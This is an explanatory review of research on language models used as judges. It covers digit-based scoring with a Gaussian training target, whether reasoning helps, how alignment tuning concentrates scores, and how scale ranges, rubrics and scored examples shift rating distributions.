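In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* changed the prompt for rating LMCA critiques to ask for a single digit from 0 to 9, and used the expected value of that digit as the rating. Qwen 3.6-27B can then rate a critique in one forward pass, a single run of the network with no written reasoning, and it gives the same rating every time.

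This set-up also makes training easier, because a judge that answers directly can learn from the ratings alone. A judge that reasons first would need examples of good reasoning, and the LMCA experts mostly gave ratings without comments.

The researchers still had to choose a target distribution over the digits for each expert rating. The standard method, cross-entropy, rewards only the probability on the correct digit. Chiang and colleagues point out that if the correct score is 1, this method penalises probability on 5 no more than probability on 2.

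Training on the expected value takes distance into account but constrains only the mean of the distribution. A judge can match an expert rating of 0.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 1, with none near 0.5.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* avoids this with a target shaped like a bell curve (a Gaussian) over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating:

target(*k*) is proportional to exp(−(*k* − centre)² ÷ (2 · width²))

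loss = −sum over *k* of target(*k*) · ln P(*k*)

The next table applies both losses to an expert rating of 0.5, which is 4.5 on the digit scale if the digits 0 to 9 divide the range from 0 to 1 evenly. For illustration, the target's width is one digit. In the first two rows, each digit not mentioned has a probability of 0.1%.

| Judge's digit distribution | Expected digit | Squared error of the expected digit | Loss against the Gaussian target |
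|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% on 0 and 49.6% on 9 | 4.5 | 0 | 6.91 |
| 49.6% on 4 and 49.6% on 5 | 4.5 | 0 | 2.54 |
| Same as the target | 4.5 | 0 | 1.42 |

Squared error is the same for all three distributions, but the Gaussian target strongly penalises the first. It also penalises the second for being too certain, which is appropriate when expert ratings are imprecise. The first distribution would not harm a user who takes only the expected value, but it would mislead anyone who sampled a score, took the most likely digit or treated the spread as a sign of uncertainty.

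The Gaussian target pulls scores slightly inward at the ends of the scale, where half of the bell curve is cut off. With a width of one digit, a judge that learned the target perfectly would have an expected digit of 0.52 for a rating of 0, or about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1. For a rating of 1, it would give about 0.94. Its scores would therefore be slightly less spread out than the expert ratings.

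### What the training changed

The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways and, for each split, trained a small set of added weights for three epochs. Training lowered the weighted ranking error on the test critiques in all five splits and closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8. The trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models reasoned before rating, and the researchers averaged their ratings over three runs.

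Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. The untrained model's average of 0.72 for model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower included many near-perfect scores:

| Critiques rated 0.1 or lower by the expert | Number | Scored at least 0.9 before training | Scored at least 0.9 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 10% | 0% |

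The fall in ranking error is better evidence than the zeros that the judge learned to tell critiques apart. A judge that lowered every score by the same amount would also stop giving 0.9s, but its ranking error would not change.

The difference between 29% and 10% suggests that the untrained model favoured the style of machine-written text. LMCA used LLM judges to select model-written critiques, which favours bad critiques that judges overrate. The researchers caution that this selection could also explain the difference, though they consider it fairly weak, and it did not target Qwen 3.6-27B in particular.

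To test whether the judge had learned only stylistic cues, the researchers had it rate rewritten versions of the critiques. Both before and after training, its ratings stayed very close to those of the originals, and the trained judge kept its advantage. Memorised wording therefore cannot explain the gain, though the judge could still rely on superficial cues that survive rewriting.

Mandarin translations gave less consistent results. On two of the five splits, the trained judge ranked the translated critiques worse than the untrained model did. Training may have been too short, as a longer run on the fourth split suggests:

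| Ranking error, fourth split | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 3 epochs | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 12 epochs | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The longer run roughly halved the untrained model's error in English, even though it trained on only 262 critiques instead of 343 because the researchers kept some for validation. This result does not settle the Mandarin question, since three epochs had already helped on this split.

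### Reasoning before scoring

Wang and colleagues found that having a judge write out its reasoning before scoring (chain of thought) can leave little spread in its probabilities over the digits. It also often made the judges perform worse.

Suppose that a judge's reasoning leads to an 8 in 60% of runs and to a 5 in the other 40%, and that the model then puts nearly all the probability on the digit its reasoning supports. The distribution in each run collapses to a narrow peak at 8 or 5, although the average over many runs is 6.8. The uncertainty now shows up as differences between runs, and the expected value from a single run is hardly more informative than the most likely digit. Averaging several runs recovers the lost information. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) also finds single runs of reasoning judges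 noisy and combines several independent ones.

In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, reasoning helped somewhat. These ranking errors are for models without the special training:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.108 | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.065 | 0.050 |

Reasoning lowered the error by 8% for Qwen and 23% for Opus. Averaging three runs restored some of the spread that a single chain of thought removes, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier study. The Opus comparison is also less direct because Anthropic does not provide the model's token probabilities. The researchers instead turned off extended thinking, asked for a rating from 0 to 99 and averaged eight answers.

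The task probably matters too. A critique can sound convincing but fail on one logical step, as in the Aunt Dahlia example, and a judge may find the failure only by working through the argument. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in small Qwen3 models choosing between two responses. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where the judge has to check steps. It helped little with safety and knowledge questions and sometimes made the choices worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

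The effect of reasoning also varies with the model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports an average score of 84.45 with reasoning and 75.57 without it on a multilingual test of Qwen 3 models with at most 4 billion parameters. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Qwen3-30B's verdicts on difficult comparisons became much less consistent without reasoning, while those of stronger models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed about as consistent or became more so. However, a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared its judge, OLMo2-32B, with human annotations and found better agreement when the judge gave the score before the explanation. With the score first, the explanation could be dropped, which cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10.

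Training can make a judge's reasoning more useful, but the result depends on which model wrote the reasoning used for training. The judge that Chiang and colleagues trained on its own reasoning had an average correlation of 0.650 with the reference scores, compared with 0.623 for a similar judge without reasoning. When they trained the judge only on reasoning written by GPT-4, the correlation fell to about 0.556, below that of the judge without reasoning.

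### The judge's uncertainty and people's disagreement

A judge's probabilities over digits show its own uncertainty about which score to give, and they may not match the distribution of scores that different people would give. For example, a judge can put 95% of its probability on 3 for a speech that half the raters score 1 and the other half score 5. A judge that misunderstands a text can also spread its probability over the whole scale when every rater gives the text a 4.

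The expected value can hide the difference between a judge's probabilities and the distribution of human ratings. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to rate answers from 0 to 100, gives the example of a judge that assigns 60% probability to 30 and 40% to 40, for an expected score of 34. That score may be a good estimate of the average human rating, but the 60% does not mean that six in ten people would answer 30.

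Wang and colleagues compared the spread of their judges' distributions with disagreement among annotators and found only a weak correlation. Training on a Gaussian target would not necessarily strengthen that correlation. Most LMCA critiques have ratings from only one or two experts, too few to measure how much experts disagree about each critique, so the researchers largely choose the target's width themselves. A judge meant to predict the spread of human ratings needs those ratings as its training target, as in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

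## Score concentration before and after alignment training

How a judge divides its probability among the digits depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions (instruction tuning) and to give answers that people prefer (preference tuning). Researchers often call these two steps alignment training. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether alignment training causes score concentration, a judge's overuse of a few particular scores.

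### Four judges before and after tuning

Sato and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of four models from 2023 and 2024 (Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen 2), each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 9, the models rated translations in seven language pairs, grammar corrections in three English and Japanese datasets, and the difficulty of words in nine languages. For each text, the researchers sampled ten answers, discarded any that were not numbers, changed numbers below 0 to 0 and numbers above 9 to 9, and averaged the results.

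The untuned models' scores had varied distributions. The tuned models' scores mostly piled up around 8, even where the human scores had a very different shape. Sato and colleagues measured the change with excess kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a tall centre and a few distant values. It changed most for translations from English to German, where the human scores had an excess kurtosis of 1.48:

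| Judge | Kurtosis, untuned | Kurtosis, tuned | *r* with people, untuned | *r* with people, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The paper gives the tuned Qwen's kurtosis as 4.21 in two places and 21.05 in another. The higher figure is identical to Llama's, so it is probably a copying error.

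Gemma is the clearest case of harm from tuning. It had some ability to tell better German translations from worse ones before tuning and almost none afterwards.

### Where tuning did not have this effect

The other three models correlated slightly better with people after tuning, despite their higher kurtosis. Counting every combination of model and dataset shows how common this was:

| Task | Combinations | Kurtosis rose after tuning | *r* rose after tuning |
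|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 28 | 15 | 24 |
| Grammar corrections | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Word difficulty | 36 | 30 | 33 |

For translations, kurtosis fell in almost half the combinations. The kurtosis of Llama's scores for Romanian-to-English translations fell from 0.56 to −1.45, while their correlation with human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.77. Sato and colleagues therefore still recommend tuned models as judges.

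The four models also differed in how closely their score distributions matched the human one. For translations from Estonian, the human scores had a kurtosis of −1.24, typical of a flat or two-peaked distribution. The tuned Llama's scores had a similar kurtosis of −1.09, but the tuned Gemma's had a kurtosis of 11.64. The claim that tuned judges produce the same peak regardless of the texts therefore fits Gemma and Mistral better than Llama and Qwen.

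Scores were least concentrated for translations from Nepali and Sinhala. Sato and colleagues suggest this is because these languages are rare in the data used for tuning. It could also be that translations between widely used languages are better, so more of them deserve an 8.

### What kurtosis misses

The untuned models may look unbiased only because their answers are partly random, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge. Averaging ten answers strengthens this effect. A judge that picked each digit from 0 to 9 at random would have an excess kurtosis of −1.22. Averaging ten independent random digits divides that by ten, giving −0.12, which is almost the same as the untuned Gemma's −0.11 for Estonian. Gemma was not answering at random there, since its scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the human ones, but its low kurtosis doesn't show this.

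High values are also easy to misread. If a judge uses only two scores and gives the rarer one to a share *p* of the texts, then

excess kurtosis = 1 ÷ (*p* × (1 − *p*)) − 6

| Share of texts with the rarer score | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 50% | −2 |
| 21% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 15.1 |
| 0.75% | 128 |

Gemma's kurtosis of 128 is what a judge would get by giving the same score to all but seven or eight of 1,000 translations. The kurtosis would be the same whether those few translations all got a 7 or all got a 0.

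Sato and colleagues prefer kurtosis to variance because they want to detect a pile-up on particular values rather than a narrow distribution in general. Kurtosis does this well when one score dominates almost completely, but it misses the pile-up when a judge splits its scores evenly between 7 and 8, as the first row of the table shows. *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* adds that kurtosis is usually of interest only for roughly symmetric distributions, and scores piled up at 8 on a scale that ends at 9 are rarely symmetric. The share of texts at the most common score, reported with the standard deviation, would be easier to interpret.

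### Does concentration make judges less accurate?

Sato and colleagues report a correlation of −0.60 between kurtosis and *r* for both translations and grammar corrections, and conclude that stronger concentration lowers accuracy. Their published figures give that value only for the tuned models. Including the untuned models weakens the correlation for translations to about −0.33, because those models have low kurtosis but mediocre accuracy.

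Even among tuned models, the correlation could reflect differences in general ability. In all seven language pairs, Gemma and Mistral had higher kurtosis and lower accuracy than Llama and Qwen. But Qwen was already the most accurate model, or tied for most accurate, in all seven pairs before tuning. A weak judge may bunch its scores and rank texts badly without the bunching causing the bad ranking.

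Comparing one model with itself avoids this problem. Here are the changes in Gemma's scores after tuning:

| Translations | Rise in kurtosis | Change in *r* |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 127.9 | −0.25 |
| English to Chinese | 21.6 | −0.07 |
| Estonian to English | 11.8 | −0.08 |
| Russian to English | 9.3 | −0.08 |
| Romanian to English | 3.3 | +0.10 |
| Sinhala to English | 2.3 | +0.14 |
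| Nepali to English | 0.8 | +0.16 |

Gemma became less accurate in the four language pairs where its kurtosis rose most and more accurate in the other three. Mistral and Llama also gained the least accuracy on English to German, where their kurtosis rose most. These patterns support the paper's conclusion better than the overall correlation does. Similar quality among the German translations cannot fully explain Gemma's result, because Gemma detected differences among the same translations before tuning.

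Sato and colleagues also suggest using low kurtosis to choose a judge when no human scores are available. This is risky because a judge that answered at random would also have low kurtosis. The method makes sense only for choosing among judges already known to rank texts reasonably well.

### Lost diversity or better judgment

Sato and colleagues attribute score concentration to tuning's known side effect of making models' answers less varied. For example, West and Potts (2025) found in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* that tuned models chose 7 too often when asked for a random number.

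A judge whose scores for the same text vary little between runs can still use the whole scale across different texts. But tuning may also make scores for different texts more similar, by pushing nearly all the probability onto the most likely digit. A judge that always gave the most likely digit would give both texts A and B from the previous section a 7 every time, so averaging ten runs would not separate them.

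Better instruction following could also produce a peak in the scores. A base model may not follow a prompt to rate a translation, while a tuned model follows it and gives most good translations an 8. This kind of concentration should appear mainly where the texts are similar in quality, and accuracy should rise with it. Lost diversity, by contrast, should narrow the scores even where people see large differences in quality.

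Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, measures diversity separately from the ability to give a valid answer, although for random numbers instead of ratings. He asked 15 pairs of base and tuned models for a random whole number and calculated the probability of each answer directly. To get both to respond with a number, he showed the base models two worked examples and made the tuned models continue from the word "Answer:". The tuned model's distribution was further from uniform in all 15 pairs. For numbers from 1 to 30, the total variation distance from uniform was 0.135 for the base version of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 0.966 for the tuned version, which answered 17 almost every time.

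The OLMo 2 base model gave a valid number with a probability of 0.995, and its answers were still almost uniformly distributed. Their distance from uniform was 0.063, compared with 0.520 after tuning. Failure to follow the instruction therefore cannot explain why the base model's answers were so varied. But every number is an equally good answer to Ansari's question, whereas a judge should favour some scores over others.

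The number a judge gives most often when asked for a random number may also have little to do with the score it gives most often. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tested five tuned judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Four of them gave most answers a 3 when rating helpfulness from 0 to 4, although the most common human score was 4. None of the four picked 3 especially often when asked for a random number, so their concentration on 3 must have come at least partly from how they interpreted the task or the answers.

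A more decisive test would be to give a base model enough rated examples to work as a judge, then compare its digit distributions with those of its tuned version on texts that people rate very differently. Repeating the measurement after each stage of training would show whether instruction tuning or preference tuning has the larger effect. Sato and colleagues could not do this because the developers of the models they used had not disclosed all the tuning methods and data, and tuning a model themselves would have been expensive. The Olmo models would be better suited because their developers publish full details of the training.

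### Evidence from newer models

Direct comparisons of newer judges before and after tuning are scarce, but newer tuned judges still favour particular scores. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked for scores from 2 to 6 and found that Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models favoured 4, while Qwen 2.5 models favoured 2. The favoured score is therefore not always near the top of the scale. Without results from the untuned versions, these findings do not show that tuning caused the preferences.

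Tuning may also be changing models more than it used to. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict people's responses in hundreds of psychology experiments. Instruction-tuned models did worse than their base models, and the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The tuned models' most likely answers also matched people's responses less often, which would not happen if tuning had only made the models more deterministic. However, the experiments did not test score concentration, and even the largest gap is small.

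Tuning does not always narrow a judge's scores. Qwen-2.5-72B and other tuned judges exaggerated the differences between debate speeches. These judges were larger than the models in the study by Sato and colleagues, and the differences in quality were easier to see than in that study.

### Three remedies for a tuned judge

Sato and colleagues tried to reduce the concentration without retraining the models. They used the English-to-German translations and a set of English grammar corrections.

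Their simplest remedy was to raise the temperature, which makes sampling more random. They tried 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Higher temperatures lowered kurtosis, especially for the most concentrated judges, but did not necessarily improve accuracy. Accuracy was highest at each model's default temperature, which is 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the others. A higher temperature makes rare digits more common whether or not they fit the text.

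They also calibrated the output distribution. This method weights each of a text's ten sampled scores by how common that score is among people, divided by how common it is in the judge's output:

weight of a score = human share of that score ÷ judge's share of that score

A weighted average of the judge's scores then replaces the ordinary one. Suppose a judge gives a text nine 8s and one 7. If 8 makes up 90% of the judge's scores and 30% of the human ones, each 8 has a weight of 30/90, or 1/3. If 7 makes up 5% of the judge's scores and 20% of the human ones, the single 7 has a weight of 20/5, or 4. The text's score falls from 7.90 to 7.43. This helps if the judge gave the 7 because it detected a flaw, but magnifies an error if the 7 was due to chance. If all ten scores are 8, the average is still 8 after calibration.

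The results were mixed, as this would suggest:

| Judge | Kurtosis, translations | *r*, translations | Kurtosis, grammar | *r*, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 128.2 → 47.9 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 1.0 → 2.1 | 0.43 → 0.43 |
| Mistral | 52.9 → 3.4 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 8.5 → 0.1 | 0.25 → 0.30 |
| Llama 3 | 21.1 → 11.9 | 0.35 → 0.38 | 3.5 → 1.0 | 0.18 → 0.02 |
| Qwen 2 | 4.2 → 2.7 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 2.2 → 8.2 | 0.37 → 0.35 |

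Asato and colleagues retested calibration on their five judges and four tasks. In every task, calibration on average brought the judges' digit distributions closer to the human scores but slightly lowered rank correlation. Their own method instead lowers the probability of digits that a judge favours when asked for a random number. When that request included the task's instructions, the method raised the average rank correlation for summary coherence from 0.34 to 0.38. It brought little improvement on the helpfulness ratings, where it made the overused 3 even more likely.

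The third remedy that Sato and colleagues tried was a different score range in the prompt. On the grammar corrections, a scale from 1 to 5 lowered kurtosis for all four judges and improved accuracy for three:

| Judge | Kurtosis, 1–5 | Kurtosis, 0–9 | Kurtosis, 1–100 | *r*, 1–5 | *r*, 0–9 | *r*, 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −0.58 | 1.03 | 5.38 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | 1.95 | 8.49 | 12.09 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
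| Llama 3 | 0.73 | 3.51 | 2.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2 | 2.13 | 2.20 | 4.63 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Mistral was as accurate on the 1–100 scale as on the 1–5 scale, despite a kurtosis six times as high. Reducing concentration therefore cannot be the only way a new range helps. For the German translations, Gemma did best on the 1–100 scale, where its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.08 to a still very weak 0.14. Llama and Qwen did best on the original scale.

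Sato and colleagues think changing the range is the most promising of the three remedies, but they call it heuristic. The best range depends on the model and the task, and finding it requires texts that people have already scored. They had no theory that predicts which range will work, and changing the range does not remove the cause of the concentration.

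## Changing the rating scale, the instructions and the examples

A new score range helped some of Sato and colleagues' tuned judges, but only on some tasks. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) shows, in a much larger experiment, how far the scale alone can change a distribution. Five recent language models scored 1,700 sentences from US news articles for political leaning, 5,000 film reviews for sentiment and 5,000 online comments for toxicity, each on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and were signed (such as −5 to 5) or unsigned (such as 0 to 10).

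To compare the scales, Jo and colleagues converted every score to a position from 0 to 1:

position = (score − lowest possible score) ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

They then divided the positions into equal thirds. For political leaning, 44% to 67% of texts fell in the middle third, depending on the scale, compared with 19% for the human labels. For toxicity, the share in the top third ranged from 8% to 52%, compared with 43% for the human labels.

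Many of the models' middling political scores may be correct rather than a sign of extreme caution. The human labels describe the outlet that published each sentence, not the sentence itself, and a left-leaning newspaper prints many neutral sentences. The prompt also told the models to choose the midpoint whenever the evidence was missing, mixed or unclear.

The same models on the same scales gave most film reviews scores near the top or bottom. They put 39% to 48% of reviews in the bottom third of the scale, 32% to 44% in the top third and 8% to 27% in the middle. These scores matched the human labels most closely, although people used the middle somewhat more. These judges therefore have no general tendency to score in the middle of a scale.

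### Why negative numbers made comments look more toxic

The sign of the scale had the largest effect on toxicity ratings. On signed scales that allowed decimals, 47% to 52% of comments scored in the top third, compared with 12% to 22% on the matching unsigned scales.

The prompt asked for the lowest score when a comment was not toxic, which would be −5 on a scale from −5 to 5. Jo and colleagues think that the models tended to treat 0 as "not toxic" instead. A judge that did so would use only the upper half of the scale and would give 2.5 to a comment halfway between harmless and extremely toxic. That score is 0.75 of the way up the scale, in the top third. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same comment would get a 5, in the middle third.

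People also respond differently when the numbers on a scale change. In a 1991 survey experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, even though the ends had the same verbal labels. Jo and colleagues recommend scales without negative numbers for qualities such as toxicity, which have no opposite.

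The human figure of 43% does not show which scale is right, because the human toxicity label is the share of annotators who called a comment toxic. A mildly rude comment could get the maximum score if every annotator called it toxic.

### How much of the change is rounding

On average, changing one feature of the scale moved a text's position by about 0.10 and put about 20% of texts in a different third of the scale. Some of this movement comes from rounding. A three-point scale has only the positions 0, 0.5 and 1, so a text that a judge would otherwise place at 0.7, in the top third, moves to 0.5, in the middle third.

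If a judge's opinions were spread evenly over the scale and it always rounded to the nearest point, switching from decimals to whole numbers would have the following effects:

| Points on the scale | Average move, rounding alone | Average move, observed | Texts in a new third, rounding alone | Texts in a new third, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.146 | 17% | 18–20% |
| 21 | 0.013 | 0.078 | 2% | 18–20% |

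Rounding could explain most of the change on the shortest scales but very little on the longest. The rest may come from the models interpreting the two scales differently, or from ordinary variation between runs. Comparing two runs on the same scale would have separated these two explanations, but Jo and colleagues do not make that comparison.

Adding a detailed rubric to the instructions did not make the scores more stable. It changed the share of texts that switched thirds by less than a percentage point, which suggests that vague criteria did not cause the problem. More reasoning helped only slightly in the three models tested. At the highest reasoning setting, the share of texts that switched thirds when the sign changed fell by 2.6 percentage points, and there was no clear improvement when the number of points changed.

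### Comparing 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had both twelve graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed on all three. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and answers to open-ended questions. The students used different scales for the same benchmark in sessions about a week or more apart, to make their earlier ratings harder to remember.

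Li and colleagues averaged the ratings within each group and compared the two averages using the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation:

| Scale | Reliability of the human panel | Reliability of the judge panel | Agreement between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

They conclude that 0–5 gives the best agreement, but its lead over 0–100 is only 0.013. When they reran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 0–100 scale at four temperatures, its agreement with people varied between 0.704 and 0.784 with no steady trend. The 0.013 lead is based on the average of six judges, which should be more stable than a single judge, but it could still easily be noise.

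The weak result for 0–10 is more consistent, since all six judges agreed less with people on that scale than on 0–5. But all six were compared with the same human ratings, which may have caused the weak result. The judges agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales, while the people agreed with one another least on 0–10.

Most of the human drop came from the six men. The reliability of their ratings fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale, while the women's hardly changed (0.933 and 0.932). The men's agreement with the judges also fell more, from 0.839 to 0.751, while the women's fell from 0.831 to 0.805. With groups this small, one or two men who used the 0–10 scale unusually could have produced much of the result.

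The best scale also depended on the task. For open-ended questions, 0–10 gave the highest agreement (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5 and 0.470 for 0–100). For sentence similarity, 0–100 did best. The study is therefore better evidence for trying several scales on texts that people have already rated than for always using 0–5.

### What four scored examples changed

Examples can show a judge how people use a scale without changing the scale itself. While developing their test for replacing human raters, Calderon and colleagues added four randomly chosen examples, each with its human score, to the prompts of several judges. On the SummEval summaries, this changed the distributions dramatically. The table gives the percentage of summaries at each score for Gemini 1.5 Flash, with means and standard deviations calculated from those percentages:

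| Fluency | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 88 | 4.76 | 0.68 |
| Gemini, no examples | 0 | 18 | 54 | 27 | 1 | 3.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemini, four examples | 0 | 1 | 7 | 24 | 68 | 4.59 | 0.66 |

| Coherence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 14 | 36 | 20 | 25 | 3.46 | 1.15 |
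| Gemini, no examples | 4 | 39 | 52 | 5 | 0 | 2.58 | 0.65 |
| Gemini, four examples | 2 | 16 | 53 | 25 | 4 | 3.13 | 0.80 |

Without examples, Gemini's fluency scores had the same spread as the human ratings, but the whole distribution was 1.65 points too low. Adding examples removed nearly all of that gap and cut the Wasserstein-1 distance from 1.65 to 0.23. GPT-4o's scores shifted in the same way, and its share of 5s rose from 3% to 58%.

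The examples helped less with coherence, where people used the whole scale. Gemini's mean moved about 60% of the way to the human mean, but its spread ratio rose only from 0.57 to 0.69. Gemini still gave a 5 to just 4% of summaries, while people gave a 5 to 25%.

Gemini could have raised its fluency scores just because it learned from the examples that high scores are common. If 88% of summaries have a fluency score of 5, four random examples will all have a 5 about 60% of the time (0.88⁴). A judge could also learn something more useful from the examples, such as that the experts did not mark summaries down for being entirely in lower case.

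Gemini's correlation with the experts also rose, from 0.47 to 0.60, but it may not have ranked the summaries any better. The correlation combines scores for four aspects of quality, and the experts scored fluency and factual consistency much higher than coherence and relevance. Raising every fluency score by the same amount could therefore increase the correlation without changing the order of the summaries on any aspect.

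Scored examples can also distort a judge's scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested small changes to prompts that contained a reference answer with a score. It found that changing the order of the rubric or the labels for the scores mostly left the overall distribution unchanged, but changing the score attached to the reference answer had a substantial effect. An example with an unrepresentative score could therefore pull a judge's scores in the wrong direction.

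### Central tendency in scoring clock drawings

Central tendency, the tendency to avoid both ends of a scale, matters more when scores at the ends call for action. Doctors use the Clock Drawing Test to screen for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing a set time, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave language models 597 such drawings, about 100 at each score.

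Without examples, GPT-5 was within one point of the clinical score for 92% of the drawings, slightly better than the best image model trained specifically for the task. But it gave a 0 to only 35% of the drawings with a clinical score of 0, and a 5 to only 22% of those with a clinical score of 5. Most of its errors on these drawings were of a single point, so they still counted toward the 92%.

Some movement toward the centre of the scale is unavoidable, because a wrong score for an item that should get a 0 can only be too high, and one for an item that should get a 5 can only be too low. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by comparing GPT-5 with the trained image model. Errors toward the centre made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the image model's, so GPT-5 had an additional tendency toward the centre.

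They tried two changes to the prompt:

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Mean absolute error | True 0s scored 0 | True 5s scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical wording, no examples | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Clinical wording, 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| No clinical wording, no examples | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The 30 examples, five for each score, helped considerably at the top of the scale but only a little at the bottom, where a missed impairment is most serious. The second change removed medical language to test whether it made the model overly cautious. The scores got worse overall, so caution about medical topics probably does not explain the model's tendency toward middle scores.

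Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can recognise extreme drawings but avoids giving them extreme scores. Its scoring at the bottom of the scale is consistent with this. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the true 0s but to only two of the true 1s, so it could tell the two groups apart, but its cutoff for a 0 was too low.

At the top of the scale, GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to only 22 that deserved a 5. A tendency to give too few 5s would not explain this, because a judge with only that tendency would still give them more often to the better drawings. Without examples, GPT-5 apparently could not reliably distinguish a 4 from a 5, and adjusting its scores afterwards could not fix that.

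### Do judges inherit the habits of human raters?

Managers tend to avoid low scores when they rate employees. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) collects published company data in which managers rarely use the two lowest of five ratings and give most employees the middle rating or the one above it. To see whether a language model does the same, Rilke and Sliwka asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index.

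On an ordinary scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", about 60% of the S&P 500 chief executives got the middle rating, "meets expectations". Rilke and Sliwka then defined each score as a fifth of the group, so that a 1 meant the worst 20%. GPT-5-mini still gave only 0.2% of the executives a 1 and 3.4% a 2. Rating five executives in the same prompt spread the scores out more, but the share of 1s reached only 0.8%.

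Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this tendency from text written by people. Performance reviews and public writing about business leaders are mostly favourable and seldom call anyone a failure. Zhang and colleagues propose a related explanation for the clock drawings, that preference tuning passes human raters' dislike of extreme scores on to the model.

Uncertainty could explain the bunching without any inheritance. The prompt contained only the executive's name, the company and the year, so GPT-5-mini had to rely on what it had learned in training. A judge that has little information about an executive should avoid both 1s and 5s. But this would give an average near 3 on a scale defined by fifths, and GPT-5-mini's average was 3.57, so uncertainty doesn't explain the leniency. Favourable text about executives is a plausible cause.

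Both tendencies could be changed. In a second study, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five set levels of quality, and a separate instance of the model rated them. The rater was again lenient on the ordinary scale, but when it rated five applications at once on the scale defined by fifths, it gave each score to about 20% of the applications. This test was fairly easy, because the same model had written the differences in quality that it had to detect.

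A third study used people's work on a transcription task. The model was given the number of images out of ten that a worker had transcribed correctly, along with the mean and standard deviation for all workers. On the scale defined by fifths, the leniency and the bunching disappeared. On the ordinary scale, 56.5% of the ratings were still in the middle, probably because the prompt didn't define what counted as meeting expectations.

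The same study compared the model directly with people who had the same information. Both had to estimate the percentage of images that a worker had transcribed correctly over the whole task, after seeing one page out of ten. The model's ratings followed this formula almost exactly:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

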